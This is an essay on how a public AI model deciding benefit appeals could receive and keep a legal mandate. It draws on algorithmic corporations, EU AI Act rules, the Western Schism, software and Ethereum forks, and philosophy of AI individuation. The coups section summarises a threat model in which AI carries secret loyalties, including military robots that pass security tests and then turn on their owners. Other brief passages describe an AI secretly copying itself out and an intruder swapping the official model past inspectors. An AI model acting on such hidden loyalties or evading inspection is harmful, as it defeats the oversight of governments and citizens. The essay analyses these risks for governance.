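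Thick identity sorts AI systems into distinct, lasting agents with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the one that did wrong. Arbel and colleagues think the law will also need this, because an owner can't foresee or watch everything an agent does. They compare penalizing the AI to punishing a shop worker who commits a crime at work, whether or not the employer is also liable. They assume that anything that pursues goals will tend to change course when its present course hinders those goals, and they do not claim that AIs are conscious.

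To show why it matters how the law counts agents, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a world in which Anna is blamed for whatever either twin does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead each twin is satisfied whenever either gets her way, the two behave as a single agent, and the law has to punish both to deter either. So the law has to count agents by their goals, because bodies and names are a poor guide.

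Copying makes it very hard to identify an agent over time. Someone may copy only an agent's weights, or its instructions too, or everything it has learned in a conversation. When two copies each have part of the original's memory, neither is obviously the original. An agent can also change piece by piece, through new weights and then new instructions, until nothing of the first version remains. Inspecting the weights doesn't settle these cases. Arbel and colleagues propose a way around these puzzles rather than solving them.

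They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a registered company that humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners must by law disclose who they are. Whoever holds its secret digital key acts for it. The keyholder can give other AIs limited permissions, so that one copy may only inspect network settings while another may spend up to $100. A bank checks the permission against a public registry and doesn't need to know whether today's copy is the same agent as yesterday's. Any act with valid permission counts as the company's, so the company can't argue in its defense that one of its copies went too far.

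Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop inside such companies without any official measuring goals. An AI needs money for computing power, and the company holds that money, so its managers have good reason to share control only with AIs whose goals match their own. Companies that choose badly will waste their assets and disappear.

Under this scheme, a copy of the weights has no claim to the company's money or contracts unless the company grants one. Arbel and colleagues compare weights left in a folder to DNA in a test tube. The weights can do nothing until somebody runs them. An AI that secretly copied itself out would have trouble buying computing power, since sellers would prefer customers they could sue.

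Much of this suits a public office. The regional government's version would lack the agency's key, just as a runaway copy lacks the company's. But the route to thick identity that Arbel and colleagues hope for doesn't carry over, because it depends on competition. A tribunal doesn't go bankrupt when it decides badly, and a claimant can't take her appeal elsewhere, so inspection and appeal would have to replace market pressure. Their rule that the key is decisive would also make rulings official when they were issued with a stolen key. That is tolerable in commerce, where the loss falls on a company that guarded its key badly. For someone whose benefit the thief has stopped, it would be tolerable only with a right to a fresh hearing.

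The scheme is also untested, and the prediction that badly run companies will die out rests on an analogy with ordinary firms. The closest thing to a trial may come from Argentina, whose government sent Congress a bill for "automated companies" on 29 May 2026. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib support making such companies liable, with their own assets, for harm their agents cause. They object that the bill provides for no registry, keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim might never find out which company to sue.

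Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that legal personality is a status communities grant for practical reasons. They focus on addressability, meaning a stable name through which people can find something and hold it to its obligations. Their precedent is the ship, which a court can arrest and sell to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or unknown. They suggest treating ownerless AI agents in a similar way.

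Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, read the same practice differently. They say that arresting a ship gives the court power over property whose owner is absent and doesn't make the ship a person. They also conclude that when a river has legal personality, the person is an organisation connected with the river, because lawmakers can create or abolish an organisation but not a river. Their reading is more useful for a public model, because Parliament could abolish the office of deciding appeals and the weights would still be on thousands of hard drives.

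### Who answers for an altered model now

Alexander and colleagues find that lawmakers and courts have classed AI systems as objects wherever they have ruled on the matter, so responsibility normally falls on a person or an organisation. A Canadian tribunal took this view in 2024 in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, where a passenger had relied on wrong information about fares from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same argument would probably fail for a tribunal agency that blamed its model.

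It is less obvious who is responsible when one organisation publishes a model and another retrains it. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it was trained. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an organisation that modifies a model becomes a provider if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes the difference is significant if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

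Computing power is counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Modifiers who can't find or estimate the original figure use a fixed one. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, gives it as a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

That threshold is very high. Suppose the regional government retrains a model like Apertus, whose developers used 15 trillion tokens, on 100,000 past appeals of about 1,000 tokens each. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so one pass through the appeals would use about 1/150,000 of the original computing power. The region would need about five trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Yet 100,000 well-chosen examples might be enough to make the model refuse many more claims. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning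 will fall below the threshold and presents this as support for innovation.

Even above the threshold, a modifier's duties usually cover only the modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the model has systemic risk, however, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk obligations and notify the Commission. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that nothing the original provider later does to its model, including fine-tuning, counts as making a new model. Under these guidelines, a successor from the same developer is therefore legally the same model, even if it makes very different decisions. A country that cared about constancy would need a stricter rule for its official version.

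The Commission's threshold determines who must document a general-purpose model, but not who is accountable for a wrong decision. Other parts of the AI Act come closer to determining that. They classify as high-risk the systems that public bodies use to judge people's eligibility for benefits, and anyone who adapts a general-purpose system to that use takes on the duties of a high-risk provider, however little they retrain it. Once those rules apply, the region would have obligations for its own rival version.

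Privately held copies are harder to correct. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer's corrections reach only the users who choose to install them. This is a problem for the charity's clients if the charity never installs a correction. It matters less for the official version, because the law has named an operator who must install corrections.

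Registering a model doesn't make its decisions lawful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) observes that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not whether anyone validly gave it legal authority or who is responsible for it. The paper cites Australia's Robodebt scheme as an example of harm at scale. From 2015, the government unlawfully used averaged income figures to claim debts from welfare recipients. People knew which system was official and which department ran it, but ministers still took years to abandon the scheme. Designating one version of a model as official can likewise identify which version counts without ensuring that anyone answers for its decisions in time.

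### Borrowed authority

Critics can still say that the model's authority is borrowed, because whoever names the official version can name a different one.

The law can make delegated authority hard to take back, as it did for English judges. Under the early Stuarts, judges served at the king's pleasure, and James I dismissed his chief justice, Edward Coke, in 1616 after Coke had resisted him. The Act of Settlement of 1701 let judges keep their posts during good behaviour, unless both houses of Parliament asked for their removal. The Crown still appointed judges, but it could no longer get the ruling it wanted by replacing them. Parliament could similarly give a model a fixed term during which nobody may alter its weights or instructions.

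The algorithmic corporation offers much less protection. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that a human owner might take all the company's assets as dividends and wind it up, so its AI managers would be in roughly Coke's position.

Tenure helps a model less than it helped English judges. Coke could and did refuse an order, but a model can't be relied on to resist retraining by the people who control its servers, so its independence depends on staff, auditors and courts who will stop the agency from breaking the rules. Tenure also protects mistakes, and if the official version turned out to refuse everyone with a particular illness, nobody would want to wait three years for its term to end. Parliament could let the agency suspend the model and send appeals to human adjudicators, while keeping for itself the power to replace it. But a minister who found the model too generous could then suspend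 it just before an election, so suspensions would need a time limit and court review.

Weber noticed that borrowed authority can bring considerable power. He thought an elected minister dealing with trained officials is like an amateur facing an expert, because the officials know the files and guard their knowledge. A model that decides a hundred thousand appeals a year would have a similar advantage over the parliament that appointed it.

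The critics are right that the model would have no authority left if parliament withdrew the office. The same is true of judges, and few people infer that judges have no authority. The objection is stronger against the view that the model itself holds the mandate. Under designation, the mandate belongs to the office, and the people who can be held to it are those who choose the model version and answer for its errors.

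### Two popes from one election

Designation also breaks down when two bodies each claim the right to designate. This happened to the Catholic Church in the Western Schism of 1378 to 1417, which began when largely the same cardinals elected two rival popes.

Pope Gregory XI died in Rome in March 1378, after bringing the papacy back from Avignon, where popes had lived for most of the century. Sixteen cardinals, most of them French, met to elect his successor while a crowd outside demanded a Roman or at least an Italian. They chose the archbishop of Bari, who became Urban VI, and treated him as pope for some weeks. He proved harsh and erratic. Over the summer most of the cardinals left Rome and declared that they had voted in fear of the mob. In September they elected Robert of Geneva, who took the name Clement VII and settled in Avignon.

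Urban and Clement each had a case for being pope. An election held under fear could be invalid, but the cardinals' behaviour in the weeks after they elected Urban suggested that they had accepted him. Nobody had clear power to decide between the two men, because church lawyers held that no one could judge a pope and that only a pope could summon a general council. Kings therefore chose for their subjects. France and Scotland followed Avignon, as Castile and Aragon did later, while England and most of the Holy Roman Empire followed Rome. Two future saints also disagreed, with Catherine of Siena supporting Urban and Vincent Ferrer supporting Clement's side. Some dioceses had two bishops. When a claimant died, his cardinals elected a successor.

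In 1409 cardinals from both sides met at Pisa, declared both popes deposed and elected a third. Neither existing pope gave way, so there were now three. Sigismund, the German king, then pressed John XXIII, the second pope of the Pisan line, to summon a council at Constance. It opened in 1414, and the following April it declared that its power came directly from Christ and that even a pope had to obey it in ending the schism. The council deposed John. Gregory XII, the Roman claimant, resigned after the council let him formally summon it in his own name, so his followers did not have to admit they had backed the wrong line. Benedict XIII, the Avignon claimant, refused to resign, but the Spanish kingdoms abandoned him and the council deposed him in July 1417. That November, 23 cardinals and 30 delegates from five "nations" elected Martin V, whom nearly all of Europe accepted. Benedict went on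 calling himself pope in a Spanish castle until he died.

The rival version in the benefits example comes from the same file as the official version and claims authority from the same citizens' assembly, just as Clement and Urban both claimed election by the same college. That common origin did not settle the dispute in 1378, and neither did comparing the claimants' merits. The schism ended when the people whose recognition mattered agreed on a procedure and withdrew their support from those who would not submit to it. This fits Hart's account, in which a rule of recognition exists only while officials share it. He discussed what happens when they stop, using the example of South Africa in the 1950s, when parliament and the courts disagreed about the limits of parliament's power.

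Most rival versions would be much less serious than a second pope, because the agency and the region would both accept the authority of the courts, and the region's claim would last until a judge ruled on it. A designating law can shorten the uncertainty by naming in advance the court that would decide and specifying which ruling holds in the meantime. The Church lacked this kind of provision in 1378. A true schism would need a deeper dispute, such as a region in a federation denying that the national parliament had any power over welfare. Keeping the weights secret wouldn't prevent a schism, because each side could appoint a different model.

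Published weights do make such a quarrel easier to start. Clement needed cardinals, a court and an income, while a regional government would need only a retrained copy and enough servers. It would still have to persuade its own payment offices to obey. If they did, and the dispute reached a constitutional court that both sides respected, that court would have power over both claimants to the office, as the council did at Constance.

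## The case that the freedom to fork protects the governed

In the benefits example, the regional government can retrain a copy of the official version and demand that people obey it. Open-source developers tend to see the same freedom to copy and modify as a safeguard, because people in charge of a project behave better when others can take it and continue without them. Some writers on AI now make a similar argument about whole societies. They fear rival versions less than a model that nobody outside a company or ministry can copy.

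### Why the leaders of software projects compromise

Karl Fogel, a veteran open-source developer, gives the standard version of the argument in *Social and Political Infrastructure*, a chapter of his handbook *Producing Open Source Software*. An open-source licence lets anyone copy a project's code and start a competing project. Many projects have a founder who makes the final decisions, whom developers half-jokingly call a benevolent dictator, but the licence gives her no more rights over the code than anyone else. If she keeps making bad decisions, the contributors can leave with a copy, and she loses the people who did the work. She can foresee this, so she compromises before it happens. The contributors also have a reason to settle, since a split is usually bad for everyone. Forks are therefore rare, and Fogel thinks the possibility of a fork has more influence than forks themselves.

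He compares the founder to a ruler whose people could copy the whole country at any time and move to the copy. He suggests that such a ruler would govern very differently from one whose people had to stay. He concludes that even projects without formal democracy are democracies in practice when it comes to important decisions.

This is an experienced practitioner's judgement, and it is hard to test because if the threat of a fork works, there is no fork to observe. A project without forks may have a considerate leader, or it may have contributors who can't leave. In *Forks*, another chapter of the handbook, Fogel acknowledges that most forks fail, and that when one company employs most of a project's developers, they are unlikely to join a fork the company opposes. His argument is strongest where the leader depends on the people who might leave. A tribunal agency would not depend on a welfare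 charity's programmers.

Linus Nyman and Juho Lindman, who study open-source software, describe forking as a mechanism of governance and give examples of developers who used it to leave. After Sun Microsystems bought the database program MySQL, and Oracle moved to buy Sun, MySQL's original developer started a fork called MariaDB because he doubted that MySQL would stay open. In 2010, long-standing contributors to the office software OpenOffice left to start LibreOffice over similar worries. The companies kept the original names and trademarks but could not stop the forks. Forks can also revive abandoned software, as 7 per cent did in a sample of almost 400. In the same way, a government that had built a public service on an open-weight model could keep running it if the developer went bankrupt.

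Sometimes a fork replaces the original, as in Fogel's example of GCC, a widely used program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The company Cygnus disagreed with GCC's maintainers and developed a fork named EGCS, without presenting it as the new official version. EGCS improved faster, operating-system distributors began to prefer it, and the maintainers eventually adopted its code as GCC. In the terms used for public models, a private variant became a successor because the people entitled to choose the official version chose it.

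### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave social scientists their usual terms for this. When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Fogel argues that an easy exit makes voice more effective, because leaders listen to people who could leave.

Hirschman agreed that this can happen, but he began the book with a case that points the other way. Nigeria's state railways performed badly even though they faced competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about reliable transport, and who would have complained most effectively, switched to the roads. The railways could survive the loss of revenue because the state covered their deficits. Hirschman also noted that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their critics to go into voluntary exile.

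The same could happen with a model that decides appeals. Suppose the charity with the best lawyers builds its own variant, uses it to pick the appeals most likely to succeed, and stops campaigning against the official version's mistakes. Its clients do better, but claimants without such help lose their strongest advocate. The agency's budget from parliament doesn't depend on whether the charity campaigns, so the agency is closer to the Nigerian railways than to a software project that needs volunteers.

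### The day Ethereum split in two

In 2016 a fork settled a dispute over a large sum of money on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger of who owns what that many computers store in identical copies. Its currency is called ether. The ledger also holds "smart contracts", programs that control money and run automatically. About 11,000 investors put 12.7 million ether, 14 per cent of the total supply, into one such program, an investment fund called The DAO ("decentralised autonomous organisation"), according to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*. On 17 June an attacker exploited a flaw that allowed repeated withdrawals before the program updated the attacker's balance, and drained 3.6 million ether, worth about $60 million. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) puts Ethereum's total value at the time at only about $1.5 billion.

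The fund's rules kept the thief from moving the ether for some weeks, which gave people time to argue. *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021) explains that Ethereum planned to give people power to validate transactions in proportion to the ether they held, so a thief with about 5 per cent of the supply would have become very influential. Critics replied that if people could rewrite the ledger once, they could no longer rely on it.

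Szilágyi's *DAO Wars* (2016), a post on the blog of the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind the main software, describes how developers first asked miners about a "soft fork" that would have blocked the thief's transactions. They dropped the idea after finding that it would expose the network to attack. That left a "hard fork", a change to the rules after which computers running the new software and computers running the old no longer agree about the ledger.

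It is not simple to say who made the decision. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote for the Foundation that neither it nor any other single body could decide. Its developers would instead set the default option in Geth, the Foundation's version of the software, according to an online poll called carbonvote, in which each ether counted as one vote. According to OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, the result was 3.96 million ether in favour and 0.57 million against. The majority was 87 per cent, but only about 5 per cent of all ether was voted. On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which the fund's investors could reclaim their money. Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin (2016), reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85 per cent of miners had followed. He also told users which setting would keep them on the old chain.

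The Foundation's developers wrote the change and chose how to set the default, holders of a small share of the ether expressed a preference, and miners and users made the change effective by running the software. Before the fork, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd had argued that developers have more power in this situation than they admit. He pointed out in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote* that a currency is valuable only if people agree on what the currency is. Users are free to run any version, but few want one that nobody else accepts, so whoever can coordinate users can put pressure on all of them. Whoever sets the defaults in a public model's software has the same kind of power if most offices never change them.

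The dissenters kept the old chain and named it Ethereum Classic. People who held ether before the split now had the same balance on both chains, and the old coins soon had a market price. Fortune (2016) valued them at $119 million that September, when the thief still held about 5 per cent of them. Ethereum Classic has survived, and Locke (2022), in *Ethereum Classic sees double-digit jump as 'merge' begins*, described it as one of the few places left for miners after Ethereum stopped needing them.

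Ethereum Classic survived the fork, but there were problems. The two chains accepted the same signed transactions, so Motherboard reported that customers who withdrew ether from the exchange Coinbase could copy the withdrawal onto the Classic chain and collect its coins as well. A chain with few miners is also cheaper to attack, because anyone who controls most of the mining power can replace recent transactions. *SoK* (2022), a survey of blockchain governance, cites a January 2019 press report that put the loss from one such attack on Ethereum Classic at almost $500,000.

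Both sides claimed legitimacy but meant different things by it. In its "declaration of independence", Ethereum Classic (2016) called the poll unrepresentative and complained that the Foundation had described it as unofficial until a day before deciding to fork. But its main objection, which did not depend on turnout, was that "code is law", that nobody may reverse a transaction for any reason, and that even a majority with good intentions is a "tyranny of the majority". Burns (2025), in *Why Ethereum Classic Endures*, still describes this principle as a moral commitment.

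*The Most Important Scarce Resource is Legitimacy* (Buterin, 2021) defines an outcome as legitimate if people broadly accept it and play their part in it, each expecting the others to do the same. Legitimacy in this sense has little to do with code. Buterin says the definition is descriptive and that people can accept something horrible. By his test, Ethereum's altered ledger became legitimate when exchanges, developers and users treated it as Ethereum. Broad acceptance is at most part of what political authority requires.

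The Foundation also applied its trademark to the altered chain, according to a complaint on Ethereum Classic's website. Fogel had described this pattern in software projects. He thinks there is no objective fact about which side of a fork is the original, and that an organisation holding the trademark usually settles the matter. The version of Ethereum that kept its history unchanged had to take a new name, and keeping that history gave it no claim to be the official version that others had to respect.

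This case is mixed evidence that forks protect the governed. The minority did not have to accept a decision it thought wrong, which is more than a losing side usually gets in politics. But the threat of a split did not make the leaders compromise, and the leaders were the ones who forked. Buterin's essay describes a case that fits Fogel's argument better. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company that held a large share of the coins on Steem, a blockchain for social media. Exchanges then helped him win control of its voting system by voting with their customers' coins. Much of the community moved to a copy of the ledger, named Hive, that left out the coins of those who had backed the takeover.

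### A system that is harder to turn against the public

People who favor open AI models for political reasons worry about takeovers on a much larger scale. A government that wants to use force against its own citizens has always needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991 the men who detained the Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), argues that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation in three ways.

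- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them alone, so that nobody was left to refuse an order.
- The people who build AI could give it a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and then turn on the government that had bought them.
- A few officials or executives could have sole access to AI that is better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, and use it to gain power until they could seize the rest.

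Of these dangers, publishing weights would most directly remove sole access, because others would have the same capability if they had the computers to run the model. It could also help with secret loyalties, since outsiders could search a published model for hidden behaviour, though they might not find it. It would do least about machines that obey one leader, because a citizen with a copy of the software in a government's drones would still have no drones.

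Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to share their most advanced systems with multiple stakeholders, enforce rules against misuse, and audit models for secret loyalties. They want governments to oversee AI projects more closely and to buy the AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Parliament, the courts and rival agencies could all have access under this scheme while the weights stayed secret. Their argument depends on no small group having a capability that others lack, and open release is only one way to ensure that.

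Open release also has a serious drawback, because it gives the capability to would-be plotters too. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* discusses Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first offered only to selected partners because of its cyber attack capabilities. The post predicts that similar capabilities will eventually reach open models. It argues that fewer people would then be needed to disrupt important digital infrastructure at a critical moment, which makes some kinds of coup more plausible. So open release reduces the advantage of people already in power and increases what a small group outside it can do. Which effect is larger depends on the capability, since plotters would gain little from a model that drafts appeal letters but a great deal from one that finds security flaws in power grids.

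Compound Security Unlocked's 2026 essay *Who Guards the Model?* criticises American policy for attending mostly to "misuse from below" by foreign rivals, terrorists and criminals, rather than "misuse from above" by states and corporations. In its hypothetical scenario, the United States has become authoritarian and runs a closed model with a compliant company. The state could combine tax, benefit and location records, change the definition of a threat by executive order, and classify the logs. Journalists and defence lawyers could not examine the system, and universities or local governments that relied on it could lose access overnight. Open weights would let these institutions keep working. The essay would still restrict models that have shown specific, reproducible capabilities for catastrophic harm, but leave those below a clear threshold open.

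The political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) defends openness as a constitutional matter in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She argues that a few firms are writing the rules of public life and that the people who live under them have "no exit and no voice". She proposes an alternative based on four promises. Tiering means users must prove who and where they are to get the most dangerous capabilities, while the rest stay open to everyone. Privacy means operators can prove what their machines are running without reading what users do. Federation means local bodies run AI systems and connect them through open protocols, so that no company controls the whole. Portability means users can change provider and take their history with them, as they would a phone number.

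Portability matters most to her because she thinks it turns the other promises into rights. She writes that "a person who can leave is a citizen" and a person who can't is a subject. The AI systems she has in mind are deliberately small. A county historical society, for example, might run one trained on its own archive, with a limit on computing power and a charter that lapses after three years unless the board renews it. She estimates that a first network of 100 to 150 such institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years.

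This is a defence of choice between systems more than of forks. Users could move between providers even if every provider kept its weights secret, and downloadable weights would not help someone whose history was locked inside one company's service. Open weights make it cheaper for a library or a county to become a provider. But Stanger's requirement that a community renew its system's charter comes closer to a mandate than anything that follows from publishing weights.

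### What a claimant cannot take with her

The woman who lost her disability benefit could download the official version and retrain it until it ruled in her favour, but she would still have no money for rent. Fogel's ruler is under pressure because her subjects can copy the whole territory, but a state consists mostly of things nobody can copy, such as land, courts, police and a treasury. His handbook treats such assets separately. When a project splits, its bank balance and hardware go to whoever formally owns them, and if the owners disagree, a court may have to decide. Ethereum was unusual because the ledger itself was the disputed asset.

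In *Governance without rules*, Scott Peterson, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, compares open-source projects with the bodies that write industry standards. Developers can manage with few formal rules because anyone who is treated badly can take the code elsewhere. People working on a standard usually can't, since a standard is worth little without the reputation of the body behind it. Standards bodies therefore need detailed procedures to ensure that they consider every interest. By the same reasoning, a state, which is harder to leave, needs more procedure than a standards body. Publishing the weights of a model that decides appeals would not justify weakening the claimant's right to a human hearing.

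The freedom to fork is also worth more to some people than to others. A charity with engineers or a regional government with servers can use it, but most claimants would depend on one of them. Similarly, in Hirschman's railway example, the customers who could most easily switch to lorries did so, and the rest stayed with a worse service.

Leaving also doesn't give everyone equal weight, as voting in an election does. In the Ethereum poll, a person with a thousand coins had a thousand times the say of a person with one, and miners' say depended on their computing power. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) calls the rule of one token, one vote "plutocratic" and likens it to voting by shareholders. Participation can also be very low. At Compound, a lending service that runs on Ethereum, 133 votes drew an average of 71 voters each, according to *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem*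 (2024). An election gives the woman in the benefits example the same weight as the charity's director, whether or not she owns a computer.

Forks are more useful where people do not need a common decision. The blogger Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, contrasts a pluralist democracy, which lets people with very different beliefs live side by side, with a homogenizing one, which finds the majority's values and imposes them. His example is a town that is 80 per cent Catholic, where a vote on every new building might mean that the Muslim minority never gets a mosque. He objects for the same reason to the idea that every chatbot should represent the majority's opinions. If weights are public, a religious school and a secular charity can each train a version that suits them. Welfare appeals do need a common decision, because two people with the same illness and income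 should get the same answer. People who disagree with the principles then have to go through parliament and the courts.

Defenders of the freedom to fork have the most difficulty getting from spreading a capability to authorising its use. Even if a million households ran a copy of the model, none of those copies would have a right to decide anybody's appeal. A free press is a better comparison than Fogel's copied territory. No newspaper has authority to govern, yet a government that closed them all would have a weaker claim to rule, because citizens could no longer find out what it was doing or organise against it. Freedom to fork could be a similar liberty, one that limits how anyone may hold power over others.

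On this reading, the protection comes mainly through voice. The charity could run a thousand past appeals through the published model, find that it rejects nearly everyone with a particular illness, and take the results to court or to a newspaper. This testing would require only an unaltered copy. The freedom to alter the model matters when the operator refuses to fix it, since the charity could build a corrected version and show that it works. As with GCC and EGCS, the fork would become official only if the body entitled to choose the version adopted it, and a government that had captured the agency might control that body too.

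## What would carry the mandate, and could citizens identify it?

Critics of forkable models, defenders of an office and people who value forks don't always mean the same thing by "the AI". A critic who worries about retrained copies means a file of weights, while a claimant who has lost her benefit means whatever wrote the letter telling her so. If a citizens' assembly gives "the AI" a mandate, someone has to say which of these things received it, and someone has to check a year later that the same thing is still deciding appeals.

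Philosophers have recently been asking which of a language model's activities belong to the same mind or agent, a related problem they call individuation. Most of them are interested in whether AI systems have minds or welfare, and they rarely discuss government. But each of them has to say what it takes for two conversations to be with the same AI, and giving an AI a mandate requires an answer to that too.

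### Six things "the AI" could mean

Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, reports that Raymond Douglas, Jan Kulveit and colleagues distinguish six coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's self: its weights, a single running instance, a collective of instances, a lineage, a character, or a system that includes its surroundings. They also tested whether models can adopt these boundaries and whether doing so affects their behaviour. Loi points out that a model's adopting a boundary does not make it the true one, so asking the official version what it is would not settle who holds the mandate. For a public mandate, the collective adds little to the single instance, but the law adds another candidate, the institution that operates the model.

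The simplest candidate for carrying the mandate is the weights file. Two files are the same if every number in them matches. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects this candidate as an answer to a different question, what we are talking to when we chat with a model. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives his reasons: a model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. The first two are not problems for a mandate, since a statute is also abstract and stays the same until somebody amends it. The third is a problem, because the operator's instructions can change a ruling.

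Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also reject the weights, for a different reason, in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, a 2025 manuscript that Beckmann and Butlin discuss. They hold that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. So they look for the unit whose behaviour a simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires predicts best, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. They argue that no single set predicts a model's behaviour well across all its conversations, but that a set does better for one conversation, where it can combine the general aims of a helpful assistant with the goals in the prompt.

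That makes one running copy a more promising candidate, but it isn't obvious what a running copy is. A company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, on machines that each handle many other conversations. For this reason, Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. He thinks this entity can survive a change of model halfway through if the new model continues from the conversation so far.

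Beckmann and Butlin disagree about the change of model, and conclude that a different mind finishes the conversation. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them at each later step. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude to write a line rhyming with "grab it", they found that it had represented the word "rabbit" internally before it began the line. A different model that took over after two words couldn't use those stored results. It would have to read the transcript from the start and might well aim at another rhyme. Human courts often start a hearing again when the judge falls ill partway through. A tribunal agency could do the same when its model changes, without deciding whether the new model is a different mind.

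A line of versions lasts longer than any single version. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas and colleagues) calls this a lineage. A similar idea appears in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), which trains models on different accounts of what their "I" refers to. In one account, the model is its whole family, meaning the lineage of checkpoints (states saved during training), fine-tuned copies and successors. This resembles how people think of a royal house or a political party. But a family defined this way includes every fork, so the regional government's rival version belongs to it as much as the official one does.

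Supporters of a democratic mandate may care most about character, because it seems to be where the values are. Loi notes that readers can think an unfamiliar text sounds like Claude, much as listeners recognise a guitarist in a solo they have never heard. He suggests they may be detecting a real pattern in how a system tends to respond, beyond its favourite phrases, though he says nobody has yet run the controlled tests. Beckmann and Butlin look for something similar inside the model. They describe research in which three open models played 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and between 4 and 19 dimensions of internal activity accounted for 70 per cent of the differences. If a few stable characters exist in such a space, they argue, one could count every conversation in which the same character is active as a conversation with the same mind. However, they have only partial evidence that the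 characters have natural boundaries.

A designating law would have to describe roughly the whole deployed system, meaning the weights together with the standing instructions, settings and data that the model uses. Arbel and colleagues give a good reason to include all of it. They trace an AI agent's goals to six sources: the training data, the examples and rewards of alignment training, further rewards for solving problems with checkable answers, the operator's instructions, the user's request and the environment. The weights carry only what the model learned in training, and the instructions, request and environment can change in an afternoon.

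The last candidate, the institution, stays the same as long as the law treats it as the same body. The tribunal agency can change its staff, its building and its model without becoming a new agency.

| What "the AI" means | It is the same AI if | Constancy | Uniqueness | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | every number matches | Partly | No | No |
| One running copy | the same conversation continues | No | No | No |
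| Line of versions | each version descends from an earlier one | No | No | No |
| Recognisable character | the same tendencies appear in new cases | Yes, by definition | No | No |
| Whole deployed system | weights, instructions, settings and data are unchanged | Yes, by definition | Only if the law names one | No |
| Operating institution | the law treats it as the same body | No | Yes | Yes |

A running copy lacks constancy because it ends with the appeal, and next year's claimant will deal with another copy. A line of versions can include a successor that refuses the woman who missed her assessment. The agency can outlive every policy it has ever had, and new instructions can change the rulings while the weights stay the same. The character and the deployed system do better only because I have defined them so that any change in values makes a new character and any edit to the instructions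 makes a new system. Whichever of these two holds the mandate therefore never changes, but it may no longer be the one deciding appeals.

Most candidates for carrying the mandate are not unique, because they can be copied. Every exact copy of the weights is the same file, so the region could run one and have as good a claim to the mandate as the agency. Thousands of copies may run at once, and the region can start its own. A line of versions branches whenever somebody makes a fork. Loi notes that another model, or even a human parodist, can reproduce a character. The region could also rebuild the whole deployed system if parliament had published its parts, so only a law can make the agency's system the authoritative one. The institution comes closest to being unique, although even an office can have two claimants if officials disagree about who may fill it.

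Only the institution can be held accountable. A file of weights can't pay arrears, a model's character can't appear in court, and a running copy no longer exists by the time anybody complains. The algorithmic corporation would give software money it could lose, but it would do so by placing the software inside an institution.

No candidate has all three kinds of stability, and the best arrangement combines two candidates. The institution would carry the mandate, and the deployed system would define what the institution has promised to use. This arrangement does not require settling the philosophical dispute about minds. The agency would have to show that its rulings come from the system the law describes, to meet Applbaum's demand that a government's actions reflect its decisions.

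### Fingerprints, signatures and sealed machines

An impostor model is the hardest test of this arrangement. A single claimant can't tell from her refusal letter whether someone has swapped the model, because the official version refuses some people too.

The easiest check is a cryptographic fingerprint. The standard SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one. Fingerprinting a model the size of the larger Apertus takes a few minutes on ordinary equipment. Parliament could print the 64 characters in the act. But an intruder could leave the official file on the disk for inspectors to fingerprint while running a different model.

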